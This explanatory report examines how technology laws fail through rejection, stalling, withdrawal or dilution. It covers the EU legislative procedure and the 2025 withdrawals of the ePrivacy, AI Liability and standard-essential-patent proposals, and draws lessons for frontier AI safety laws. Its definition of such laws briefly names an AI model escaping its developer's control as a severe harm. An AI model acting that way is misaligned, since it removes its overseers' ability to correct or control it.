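# Why ambitious technology regulations stall or are withdrawn, and what this implies for frontier AI safety laws

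## How can a proposed technology law fail?

Over the past decade, legislators in Europe, North America and Asia have drafted laws on personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these drafts never became law. Some lost a vote, and others stalled for years because ministers could not agree. Other drafts passed, but only after legislators removed the duties that industry most disliked.

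A *frontier AI safety law* places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models in order to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes other AI laws, such as bans on faked videos of election candidates and rules on software that sorts job applications. Legislatures have passed few frontier AI safety laws, all of them recent, so it is too early to tell from those laws how long they tend to last. The history of older technology laws is the closest evidence available.

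Other technology laws are comparable to frontier AI safety laws only if they impose similar requirements on similar firms. A law is *ambitious* here if it creates new duties for powerful firms that go beyond what those firms already do. Whether a law goes beyond existing practice is the hardest part to judge. If an AI developer already publishes a safety policy, a law requiring one changes little at first, though it does prevent the developer from quietly dropping the policy later. A law requiring outside testing before release is more demanding, so it would probably meet more resistance.

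### Three hurdles

A proposed law can fail at three stages. The first is adoption, when the legislature must pass the text and, in some systems, a president or governor must sign it. The second is when the law's duties are due to take effect. Legislators often set that date a year or more after adoption to give firms and regulators time to prepare, and in the meantime they can postpone or cut duties that nobody has yet had to obey. The third stage is open-ended, because the law must then stay in force with its main duties intact and enforceable. The length of time it does so is its *durability*.

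Legislators can reject a proposed law by voting it down. In the EU, the European Commission can also *withdraw* its own proposal before the legislators have adopted it. A proposal has *stalled* when it is still formally pending but has not moved towards adoption for a long period. *Dilution*, the removal or weakening of a law's main duties, is harder to spot because the law survives in name. It can happen before adoption or long afterwards, so a count of adopted laws will overstate how many ambitious ones kept their main duties.

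### The path of an EU proposal

The EU makes most of its laws through the *ordinary legislative procedure*. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, must then agree on the same text.

Once a proposal arrives, a committee of Parliament appoints a *rapporteur*, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. The other political groups each name a "shadow" to follow the proposal. Parliament then votes by simple majority. It can accept, amend or reject the proposal, according to the European Parliament's guide *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. In the Council, national experts work through the technical detail and ambassadors handle the political disputes. The ministers often settle on a *general approach*, an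 early political agreement that, according to the Council of the European Union's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure*, does not replace the Council's formal position.

The Council normally decides by *qualified majority*. At least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A group large enough to deny that majority is a *blocking minority*. Any thirteen states can form one. A smaller group can do so if it represents more than 35% of the population and, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, includes at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together represent well over 35% but still need a fourth state. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a coalition government that abstains because it cannot agree on a position makes a proposal as hard to pass as one that votes no. The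 country chairing the Council seldom calls a vote it expects to lose, so a blocking minority tends to stall a proposal without a recorded defeat.

Parliament and the Council reconcile their versions in *trilogues*, informal meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The rapporteur's team negotiates for Parliament, and the country holding the rotating presidency negotiates for the Council. Parliament and the Council must then formally approve any deal. If the trilogues fail or never start, the proposal stays in its first reading, which has no time limit.

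Under Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2020), deadlines begin only after the Council has adopted a formal first-reading position that differs from Parliament's. A proposal can stop at the following points in the procedure.

| Stage | What can stop the proposal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | The Commission withdraws it, Parliament votes against it, or either institution leaves it untouched | None |
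| Parliament's second reading | An absolute majority of members (361 of 720) rejects the Council's position | Three months, plus one |
| Council's second reading | Nothing ends here, but if the Council refuses any of Parliament's amendments the file goes to conciliation | Three months, plus one |
| Conciliation | A joint committee of both institutions fails to approve a common text | Six weeks, plus two |
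| Third reading | Parliament or the Council fails to approve the common text | Six weeks, plus two |

Inaction at first reading stalls a proposal, but if Parliament takes no decision by its second-reading deadline, the act passes in the Council's wording. If Parliament votes against the act at second reading, the act fails, whereas the treaty does not automatically end a proposal that Parliament votes against at first reading.

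These later stages now matter little in practice. According to the Council, more than 85% of laws pass at the end of the first reading or the start of the second. By Parliament's count, every file that reached agreement in the 2019–2024 term did so by that point. Nearly all the bargaining therefore happens in the first reading, the only phase without a deadline, so opponents can stall a law just by waiting.

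### A rejection: software patents, 2005

The European Parliament rarely rejects a proposed law outright at second reading, and the best-known technology case is more than twenty years old. The proposed directive on computer-implemented inventions would have let firms patent inventions that rely on software, from washing machines to mobile phones. Large technology companies supported it. Smaller firms and supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may reuse, argued that copyright already protected their work and that patents would bring legal costs. On 6 July 2005, after four years of work on the text, Parliament rejected the Council's version by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions.

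The margin is misleading, because Parliament was evenly divided on the substance. The European Parliament's summary *Patent law* (2005) reports that the rapporteur, Michel Rocard, told members this before the vote. All the political groups rejected the text because each feared that amendments would produce a result it could not accept. DW's *EU Parliament Rejects Software Patent Bill* (2005) reports that this was the first time Parliament had rejected a text at second reading without attempting conciliation. The vote therefore reflected a deadlock between two well-organised camps, which the second-reading deadline exposed. At first reading, which had no deadline, the same deadlock could have lasted indefinitely.

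### The Commission's power to withdraw

The Commission's lawyers derive its power to withdraw a proposal from its *right of initiative*, since no treaty article expressly grants that power. They reason that the Commission's exclusive right to propose a law includes the sole right to decide whether to withdraw the proposal. Article 293 also lets the Commission alter a proposal "as long as the Council has not acted", and requires the Council to act unanimously to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes.

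The leading test of the Commission's power to withdraw a proposal concerned EU loans and grants to neighbouring countries in financial difficulty. Parliament and the Council had been approving each package through separate legislation, which took months. In July 2011 the Commission proposed a general framework under which it would approve the packages itself. The Council wanted to keep a separate law for each package, while Parliament first preferred a looser form of delegation. In trilogues in early 2013 Parliament accepted the Council's view. The Commission warned in February, and again in April, that it might withdraw the proposal if they persisted. On 6 May the chair of the member states' ambassadors wrote to ask the Commission to reconsider, since a deal appeared very close. The Commission withdrew the proposal two days later.

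The Council sued, with ten member states in support. It accepted that the Commission could withdraw a proposal that had become obsolete, or one that had stalled for so long that it seemed likely to fail. It argued that any wider power would give the Commission a veto over laws that the two elected branches had agreed on. The Commission replied that the legislators had no right to reverse the purpose of its proposal.

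The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Council v Commission* (2015), Case C-409/13, upheld the withdrawal and set out limits on the power:

- The Commission must act before the Council does. Poptcheva (2015), in *The European Commission's right to withdraw a legislative proposal*, notes that the Court seems to have assumed that only a formal first-reading position counts, so a political deal in trilogue does not close the window.
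- The Commission has no general veto. It must give Parliament and the Council its grounds and, if they challenge it, support those grounds with "cogent evidence or arguments".
- The Commission may withdraw a proposal when a planned amendment would defeat its objectives and so deprive it of its reason for existing, but only after giving due regard to the legislators' concerns.
- The legislators can ask the Court to annul a withdrawal, because it stops them from exercising their own functions.

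The Court found that the proposal's main aim was speed and that the amendment would have kept the slow procedure. The formal withdrawal letter gave no reasons beyond citing Article 293, but the Court held that the earlier warnings were enough.

The Commission withdrew the proposal to prevent its dilution, and the Court approved. It is less clear how much the limits on withdrawal restrain the Commission. The law professor Anne Pieter van der Mei pointed out in *Protecting the Community Method* (Maastricht University) that the Commission needs a reason, but that one acceptable reason is the failure to achieve aims the Commission itself defined. The case also concerned a proposal that was about to pass in altered form, so it did not settle how much evidence the Commission needs when it drops a proposal because it foresees no agreement or because its priorities have changed. Parliament has since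 sued over one of the 2025 withdrawals, in a case that raises this point. The trade site ip fray, in *CJEU publishes European Parliament's suit against European Commission's decision to withdraw SEP* (2026), expected no decision before 2027.

The EU institutions have added procedural requirements to the Commission's power to withdraw a proposal without narrowing that power much. In a 2016 agreement on law-making, the Commission promised to give reasons for an intended withdrawal and to respond to the legislators' positions (European Parliament, *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making*). It also lists intended withdrawals in an annex to its yearly work programme, so they rarely come as a surprise. Under a newer pact with the Commission, which Parliament approved in March 2026, the responsible commissioner must discuss a planned withdrawal with a parliamentary committee if the committee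 asks (European Parliament, 2026). Neither agreement lets Parliament or the Council stop a withdrawal, though they can object to it and sue afterwards.

### Bills that expire and proposals that do not

In many countries, unfinished bills expire when a legislative term or session ends. A bill in the US Congress dies if it has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsor must reintroduce it and start over. In the United Kingdom, a bill normally falls at the end of a parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year, unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. After an American bill passes, the president, or the governor for a state bill, can veto it, and overriding the veto typically takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

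EU proposals have no expiry date. Parliament's unfinished work on a proposal lapses at each election, but the proposal remains pending and Parliament's leaders can revive the work. *Unfinished business from the ninth term* (Grošek, 2024) reports that some 174 files under the ordinary legislative procedure were still open at the end of the 2019–2024 term, about 60 of them at an early stage. After the 2019 election, Parliament's leaders resumed work on 37 ordinary-procedure files that had not yet reached a first-reading vote, noted a further 83 that had, and asked the Commission to withdraw 12 proposals.

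A stalled EU proposal remains pending until somebody, usually the Commission, decides to end it. According to Poptcheva, successive Commissions have claimed a principle of "political discontinuity", under which a new Commission reviews the proposals its predecessor left behind. A 2010 agreement with Parliament put that principle in writing, and the 2026 agreement that replaces it requires each new Commission to review all pending proposals and either confirm or withdraw them. A change of Commission therefore puts a stalled proposal at risk of withdrawal, even if no government has changed its mind about the substance.

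These differences affect how to count failures. The thousands of bills that die with each Congress include many that their sponsors never expected to pass, so the share that die is a poor measure of resistance to any particular law. In the EU, the withdrawal date shows when the Commission gave up, which may be years after the proposal lost its chance of a majority, and a count of withdrawals omits proposals that have stalled but remain pending. The failures also differ in how final they are. Any member of Congress can reintroduce an expired bill, word for word, on the first day of the next Congress. After an EU withdrawal, only the Commission, which withdrew the proposal, can bring it back.

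## Why did the EU withdraw its ePrivacy, AI liability and patent licensing proposals?

On 11 February 2025 the European Commission listed 37 pending proposals it intended to withdraw within six months. Many were technical or long out of date, but three were ambitious technology laws: the ePrivacy Regulation of 2017, the AI Liability Directive of 2022 and a 2023 regulation on standard essential patents. In an annex to its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), the Commission gave the same reason for withdrawing all three, "no foreseeable agreement".

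That phrase covered very different situations. Parliament and the Council had negotiated over ePrivacy for years without a deal. They had hardly begun negotiating on AI liability. Parliament had backed the patent regulation by a large majority, but the Council had barely discussed it.

### ePrivacy: eight years without a deal

The EU's privacy rules for electronic communications date from a 2002 directive, written when most people still communicated through telephone companies. The directive protects the confidentiality of calls and messages, and requires websites to ask before they place most cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow a person from site to site. In January 2017 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, whereas each state must write a directive into its own law. The Commission wanted the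 new text to complement the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, with more specific rules for communications.

The ePrivacy proposal would have held messaging services such as WhatsApp and Skype to the same confidentiality rules as telephone companies, and required people's consent for most online tracking. Telecoms operators stood to gain because their new competitors would have lost a regulatory advantage, while companies that earn money from targeted advertising stood to lose.

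Parliament was ready to negotiate on the ePrivacy proposal by October 2017. The member states' governments did not agree on a position until February 2021, and the trilogues that followed produced no deal. Reuters' *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* attributes the blockage to disagreements between EU countries over cookies and provisions on detecting child sexual abuse images in private messages. Reuters also reported intense industry lobbying on all three proposals.

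By 2025 the proposed ePrivacy Regulation had few defenders. heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive* reported mixed reactions to the withdrawal. Bitkom, the German IT industry association, welcomed it. Bitkom objected to the proposal's unclear definitions, overlaps with the GDPR and strict rules for communication between machines, though it still wanted a leaner regulation. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, said that after some ten years of debate "a new start makes sense". He thought the proposal was too strict on anonymous statistics and wanted browsers to send users' consent choices automatically. Birgit Sippel, Parliament's chief negotiator, called the withdrawal a missed opportunity, but she too asked the Commission for an alternative.

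The Commission also said that newer technology and laws had left this proposal "outdated", a reason it did not give for the other two. The claim has some basis for messaging, because the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 telecoms law, brought messaging apps under the 2002 directive's confidentiality rules from December 2020. That achieved part of what the Commission had proposed in 2017. The claim is much weaker for tracking. As heise online pointed out, the GDPR covers cookies only to a small extent, so the 2002 rules still govern them and the consent banners remain.

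### AI liability: how one claim would have worked

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems claim compensation. In a hypothetical case, a woman arrives at a hospital with early signs of a stroke. The hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients doctors see first, and the system rates her as not urgent. She waits four hours and loses the use of her left arm. She suspects that the system misses strokes in younger women because the developer trained it mostly on the records of older men.

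Under ordinary negligence law she would have to prove that the developer was at fault, that this fault led to the wrong rating, and that the rating led to her injury. Most of the evidence about the system would be in the developer's files. The directive would have helped her in two ways:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** She would first ask the developer for its records on training and testing. If it refused, she could show a court enough facts to make her claim plausible and ask the judge to order disclosure. This applied only to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, which include emergency triage, and the judge had to protect trade secrets. If the developer disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.
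- **A rebuttable presumption of causation.** Suppose the records showed that the developer had broken the AI Act's rule on representative training data. If that breach was reasonably likely to have affected her rating, the court would presume that it did. The developer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a version trained on balanced data gave her the same rating.

She would still have had to prove that the delay, not the stroke itself, caused the lasting damage. She also could not have relied on the presumption if she could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The directive therefore shifted part of the burden of proof without making developers pay for every harm their systems caused. Some critics wanted it to go further. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*,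 a 2023 article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* argued that patients would still struggle to hold anyone liable when doctors cannot check how a medical AI system reached its advice.

In September 2022, on the same day that it proposed the AI Liability Directive, the Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive. The product directive makes manufacturers, including software makers, pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was negligent, and it has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. According to heise online, legislators expected trouble with the AI Liability Directive, so at the end of 2023 they added further rules on software to the product directive. They adopted it in October 2024, and it is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

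The stroke patient could therefore sue the developer under the product directive, but a job applicant rejected by biased software could not. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or lost income. It also targets manufacturers and others in the supply chain, whereas the AI Liability Directive would also have applied to organisations that use AI systems. National law still covers the other cases. Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that differences between national laws do not usually change outcomes very much.

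When the Commission listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal, neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on it, partly because the AI Act came first. Bitkom argued that the AI Act and the product rules already gave enough legal certainty. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal and asked for simpler rules elsewhere too. Consumer and civil society groups disagreed, and in April 2025 the European Consumer Organisation, the Mozilla Foundation and others sent the Commission an open letter asking it to start drafting new liability rules at once.

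Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI liability proposal, protested loudest against its withdrawal. He told IAPP that the reason "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists", who in his view saw any liability rules as a threat to their business. Parliament's internal market committee voted within days to keep working on AI liability, but a committee cannot stop the Commission from withdrawing a proposal.

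Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the decision on other grounds. She told MEPs that member states would have applied the directive in different ways, and that new liability rules should probably wait until the AI Act was fully in force. Her first point is a fair criticism of directives in general, but an odd reason to withdraw this one, since the 27 national systems have even less in common without it. It would be a better argument for replacing the directive with a regulation, which the Commission had not proposed by the end of 2025.

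The timing of the announcement raised suspicion. On 11 February 2025, the day the Commission adopted its work programme, US Vice-President JD Vance criticised the EU's digital rules in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat MEP, pointed out that Vance had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen there before the withdrawal, and he asked the Commission for its documents. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* reports that he called the request a chance for the Commission to "clear up such rumours".

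The sequence alone is poor evidence that Vance caused the withdrawal. The Commission's list covered 37 proposals on subjects from airport slots to fisheries, each with its own reason, and officials are unlikely to have assembled it in an afternoon. Von der Leyen also told the same summit that the EU had "to cut red tape". American pressure in the preceding weeks, or a late addition to the list, is still possible. The Commission's internal drafts would settle the question, and Wölken has gone to court to see its papers. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation* dates his action at the EU's General Court to 26 September 2025. He argues that the Commission wrongly refused access on the ground that it was still deciding, when it had already withdrawn the patent proposal. The case was still pending at the end of 2025.

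### Standard essential patents: the price of a licence

A phone can connect to any 5G network because its maker and the network's suppliers follow the same technical standard. Many companies own patents on inventions in that standard, called *standard essential patents*, and nobody can build a working 5G phone without using those inventions. To stop the owners from exploiting this, the bodies that write standards typically ask them to license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms.

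Companies often disagree about which licensing terms are fair. A patent owner can push up the price of a licence by threatening to have a court ban the product. A manufacturer can use the technology for years while delaying payment. In its 2024 amendments, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Parliament named both abuses as problems to solve.

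Courts can value the same patent licence very differently. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), courts in England, Germany and China ruled on a licence between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE within days of each other in spring 2026. The English judge started from a licence that ZTE had sold to Apple in 2020 and decided that Samsung owed $392 million. The Munich court did not have the Apple licence in evidence and rejected it as a comparison anyway. It assumed, without citing evidence, that all the patents in a phone's cellular technology are together worth 8% of the phone's price, and arrived at $640 million.

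The Commission's proposal of April 2023 would have moved much of this work to the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), an agency that until then had handled trade marks and designs. The procedure had four main steps:

1. Patent owners would enter their patents in a public register. Until they did, they could not collect royalties or damages for them.
2. Independent evaluators would check whether registered patents were really essential to the standard.
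3. Experts could give an opinion on the *aggregate royalty*, the total price of all the patents in a standard. The Munich court had to assume this number.
4. Before suing, an owner would have to go through a procedure in which a conciliator recommended fair terms.

The expert opinions and compulsory conciliation would not have covered every product, because the Commission planned to exempt uses where licensing already worked well. Its draft described wireless communications as an area with settled practices. Phone makers might therefore have gained less than makers of cars, smart meters and payment terminals, many of whom are newer to licensing negotiations.

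Nokia, Ericsson and Qualcomm, which own many valuable patents, opposed the regulation. Nokia argued that it would weaken European companies' incentive to invest in research. Carmakers, Apple and Google supported it, as did the Fair Standards Alliance, whose members include BMW, Tesla and Amazon. Both camps doubted that the EUIPO was suited to the job. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the agency had no responsibility for European patents.

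The patent licensing proposal had the clearest support in Parliament of the three. The legal affairs committee approved it in January 2024 by 13 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 28 February by 454 votes to 83, with 78 abstentions. In the Council, governments had a first exchange of views in May 2023 and then gave priority to other parts of the same patent package. Several of them later said in a position paper, quoted by MLex, that this was "merely due to a lack of resources" and did not show a lack of commitment.

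### The attempt to save the patent regulation

Parliament's negotiators on the patent licensing proposal wrote to the Commission on 19 February 2025. In the European Parliament's *Withdrawal of the proposal for a Regulation on standard essential patents* (2025), they called the plan to withdraw it "wrong on the merits" and "politically misguided". Industry groups on the manufacturers' side also objected. CLEPA's *Industry urges Commission to advance, not withdraw the Regulation* records the views of European car suppliers and other signatories. ACT, a trade group for app developers, told governments in *The European Council deserves a fair chance* (2025) that the many patent lawsuits in Europe showed the system was not working.

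Governments disagreed. At a working party meeting in late February, ten supported withdrawal, eight opposed it and nine took no position, according to *EU Commission gets support from 10 Member States for withdrawal* (2025), an ip fray article that relied on an unofficial source. ip fray favoured withdrawal and read the result as proof that the Council could not agree.

In a note in the Council of the European Union's *The need to continue discussions on the Commission’s proposal for a Regulation* (2025), seven governments led by Germany rejected the Commission's assessment and asked it to "withdraw the withdrawal notice". Hungary and Portugal then joined them. When ministers met on 22 May, ten countries wanted to resume work on the proposal and seven defended the withdrawal, according to Marchal's *EU27 divided over resumption of work on standard essential patents*. Hungary's representative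 said it was premature to call the talks a failure because they "had not really got off the ground".

Under the Council's voting rules, the governments that had not taken sides would have decided the matter, so these positions do not amount to a deadlock. The seven countries that defended the withdrawal (Finland, Sweden, Ireland, the Netherlands, Bulgaria, Croatia and Greece) hold less than 15% of the EU's population, far short of a blocking minority. The nine that signed the German note hold about two-thirds of the population, enough to meet the population requirement for a qualified majority, but they were six states short of the fifteen they needed. Adding Austria, Luxembourg and Romania, which had opposed withdrawal in February, would still have left the supporters three states short.

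However, governments could support further talks without agreeing to a text. The German note itself asked for "a further developed proposal" that dealt with governments' concerns. Greece raised basic objections in comments that appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It argued that the procedure was slow and costly, and that stopping owners from enforcing unregistered patents would infringe their rights to property and to a court. Agreement was still uncertain when the Commission ended the process.

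The Commission's accounts of its reasons also varied. In April 2025 Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner for industry, told MEPs that the overall aim was "to push the Council to adopt a position" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission withdrew patent file to push for agreement, says industry chief*). If so, the February notice was partly a threat, and it had some effect, since France, Czechia, Hungary and Portugal then came out in favour of continuing. The Commission still adopted the withdrawal decision on 16 July. At the end of the month, a spokesperson confirmed it and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, and said that neither Parliament nor the Council had given "a clear signal of support" for the patent proposal. That is hard to reconcile with Parliament's 454 votes in favour, unless the Commission discounted them because they were cast before the 2024 election.

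The new Parliament was more divided. On 25 November 2025 it voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to maintain a lawsuit that its president had filed eleven days earlier to meet a deadline. Euronews (2025) reported that left-wing groups provided most of the support. About 80% of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, voted against, according to ip fray's *334-294 majority of European Parliament votes to sue Commission* (2025). Both von der Leyen and Marion Walsmann, the rapporteur who had steered the regulation through Parliament, belong to the EPP. Some members opposed the lawsuit simply to avoid a fight between institutions, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against the regulation.

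In *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), Parliament claims that the Commission ended the procedure early without legitimate grounds supported by "cogent evidence", and that it breached its duty of sincere cooperation by disregarding Parliament's concerns and failing to clarify its reasons. Preiss (2025) judges in *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission’s right to withdraw bills* that Parliament faces a high bar, because the 2015 ruling on withdrawals favoured the Commission even though ministers had already settled their position in that case. However, the Commission could point to a specific amendment it objected to in the earlier case, whereas it now has to defend a prediction about the Council. The positions governments took in May 2025 are evidence against that prediction.

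The case was still open in 2026. If Parliament wins, the proposal returns to where it stood before it was withdrawn, which Preiss estimates was about a third of the way through the process. ip fray points out that the Council would still not be ready to adopt it.

### Which explanation fits all three?

Critics and defenders of the withdrawals have variously attributed them to lobbying, deadlock among governments, overlap with newer law, or the priorities of a new Commission. The evidence for each explanation varies by proposal.

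| Explanation | ePrivacy | AI liability | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Industry opposed the text | Industry against, consumer groups for | Large companies on both sides |
| Deadlock among governments | Four years to reach a position, then no deal | No recorded split, talks barely begun | Governments split, but never voted on a text |
| Overlap with newer law | Partial: messaging but not tracking | Partial: injuries but not discrimination | None |
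| New priorities | Fits, but older problems already explain the failure | Fits | Fits best |

Industry lobbied hard on all three proposals, so lobbying alone cannot explain why these were withdrawn and others were not. The patent case contradicts the popular account that the Commission gave in to American technology giants, since Apple, Google and Amazon were on the losing side and the winners included two Nordic companies. In all three cases, the Commission did side with the companies that opposed new rules. But it would have done the same if it had decided for itself to cut regulation, so the outcomes don't show whether it was yielding to lobbying. Voss offered his charge about lobbyists as a likely explanation and did not produce documents.

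Lobbying may also have worked through national governments. Finland and Sweden, home to Nokia and Ericsson respectively, defended the patent withdrawal, while Germany, with its car industry, led the attempt to stop it. Corporate pressure on governments could therefore explain some of the apparent deadlock in the Council, although governments also protect large domestic companies without being lobbied.

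Overlap with newer law at best partly explains the withdrawals. The Commission gave it as an official reason only for ePrivacy. For AI liability, the argument came mainly from industry, but the Commission had proposed the AI liability and product liability directives together in 2022 as complements, which counts against it. Legislators later widened the product liability directive, which increased the overlap but still left discrimination uncovered. No newer EU law covered the licensing of standard essential patents. Preiss notes that patent owners including Nokia and Qualcomm have since promised smaller companies confidential mediation, which may help the Commission in court, but the promise came after the decision and so cannot explain it.

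Deadlock is a good explanation for the withdrawal of the ePrivacy proposal but a poor one for the other two, because legislators had put other work first. Supporters of the AI liability proposal, such as Voss, expected to start serious work on it once the AI Act was finished. On patents, the Council spent 2024 on the easier parts of the package. The Commission then treated the resulting lack of progress as a sign that agreement was impossible. A proposal can look deadlocked when legislators have only put off negotiating it until they finish a related law.

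The Commission kept the digital euro, a proposed electronic form of cash, on its list of pending proposals, which suggests that withdrawals depended on its priorities and not just on lack of progress. It had proposed the digital euro in June 2023, two months after the patent regulation. By February 2025 neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on the digital euro, so it had made less progress than the patent regulation. Pinsent Masons' lawyers called the patent decision "a complete U-turn", since recent announcements had implied that the Commission would press ahead.

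The Commission's priorities changed under the same president. Von der Leyen had led the Commission since 2019 and left ePrivacy pending throughout her first term. Her second Commission took office in December 2024 with a programme of simplification and put ePrivacy on the withdrawal list about ten weeks later. This timing alone proves little, because every new Commission reviews the proposals it inherits. The priorities explanation is more convincing because of which unfinished proposals the Commission chose to drop, and because it refused to reconsider the patent regulation after more governments asked for it.

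ePrivacy would probably have failed under any Commission, because governments had tried for years to agree and industry and privacy campaigners alike wanted a different text. The patent regulation might have survived under a Commission that still wanted it. AI liability is harder to judge. It had no recorded majority for or against it in either institution, so its survival depended almost entirely on whether the Commission was willing to wait.

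## Which EU proposals are most likely to be withdrawn?

The Commission listed its ePrivacy, AI liability and patent licensing proposals for withdrawal at the same time, but over a longer period withdrawal is fairly rare. *Responsive Withdrawal* (Reh, Bressanelli and Koop, 2020) tracks 1,288 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure from October 2006 to June 2018. It counts each proposal once for every year in which the Commission could have announced its withdrawal, which gives 3,681 "file-years". The Commission announced 151 withdrawals, a base rate of 4.1% a year.

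The yearly risk adds up, because the average proposal spent 2.9 years in the data. The Commission marked 149 different proposals for withdrawal, about 12% of the total, and two of them appeared on withdrawal lists twice. The final share will be somewhat higher, since some proposals were still pending in 2018.

The rate also depends on who runs the Commission. José Manuel Barroso's first Commission, which left office in early 2010, made only eight of the 151 announcements. His second Commission and then Jean-Claude Juncker's made the rest.

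### The lists for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The annex in which the European Commission announced its 2025 withdrawals has 37 numbered entries but covers 38 proposals, because one entry includes two proposals on public access to EU documents. Counts of the withdrawals can therefore differ by one. The Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason for 22 entries and called the other 15 obsolete.

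| Work programme | Entries marked for withdrawal | Laws regulating digital technology |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | ePrivacy, AI liability, standard essential patents |
| 2026 | 25 | None |
| 2027 | 18 | None reported |

The 2026 total overstates how much the European Commission gave up. Six of the 25 entries in that year's annex belong to one plan for new sources of EU revenue, and four concern a single convention against match-fixing in sport.

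In *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, Bonini (2026) counted 18 withdrawals for 2027. They include an energy tax reform that, according to Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026), had been stalled since 2021. The Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026) welcomed the withdrawal of two others, a regulation on late payments and the Green Claims Directive, which covered companies' environmental claims about their products.

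These totals suggest a much higher rate than 4.1%. The 2025 programme listed another 123 entries as pending, so the Commission marked 23% of all entries for withdrawal. In 2026 the share was 18%, based on the 111 pending entries in the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026*. However, the lists also include tax proposals and international agreements, which follow other procedures, and a single entry can cover many proposals. Counting only entries under the ordinary legislative procedure gives a fairer comparison over time. The Commission marked 25 of these for withdrawal in 2025 but only seven in 2026.

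The Commission's stated reasons for withdrawing proposals have become less specific. In 2025 it explained each withdrawal separately. In 2026 it gave one footnote for the whole list, citing the proposals' age, lack of progress, "potential burden" and poor fit with EU priorities. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) said only that the proposals had "failed to secure sufficient support" in Parliament and the Council. Of these reasons, burden most threatens ambitious technology laws, since every law that creates duties for firms imposes some burden.

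### Which features raise the risk

Reh and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an event when the other measured features stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80). An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, and a ratio of 0.5 means they halve.

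The table gives the main results from the model that includes all their variables. The 95% ranges follow from the standard errors they report.

| Feature of the proposal or its timing | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First or last year of a Commission's term | 4.80 | 2.9 to 8.0 |
| Concerns a core state power | 2.35 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Each further year pending | 1.82 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Each extra percentage point of Eurosceptic opinion | 1.35 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
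| Complexity, per log unit | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| Media salience, per log unit | 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| Changes the substance of the law | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.70 |

Suppose a new proposal has a 1% risk of withdrawal in the middle of a Commission's term, or odds of 0.0101. The odds grow by a factor of 1.82 each year, so if the proposal is still pending four years later, they are about 11 times higher, at 0.111, a probability of about 10%. If that year is also a new Commission's first, the odds rise by a further factor of 4.8 to 0.53, a probability of about 35%.

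Timing therefore matters most for proposals that are already old. A new Commission adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of withdrawal in this example, but would add fewer than four if the same proposal were new. Age has the largest effect in the study. The predicted probability of withdrawal rises by 83 percentage points between the youngest and oldest proposals in the data, and no other feature changes it by more than about six.

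Part of the age effect is sorting, because legislators pass the easy proposals within a few years and the ones left in the data are increasingly the ones in trouble. A long wait can also hurt a proposal's chances if the technology changes in the meantime. The regression can't separate these two effects. Not every old proposal is withdrawn, and in October 2025 the Commission still listed as pending a regulation proposed in 2004 on trade with the part of Cyprus that the Cypriot government does not control.

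Salient proposals are less likely to be withdrawn. Reh and colleagues measured salience by the number of articles about each proposal in the English, German, French and Italian press. Having about 2.7 times as much coverage roughly halves the odds of withdrawal, which would cut the risk in the example above from 35% to 20%. The researchers argue that the Commission keeps prominent proposals to show that it is determined to deal with problems people care about.

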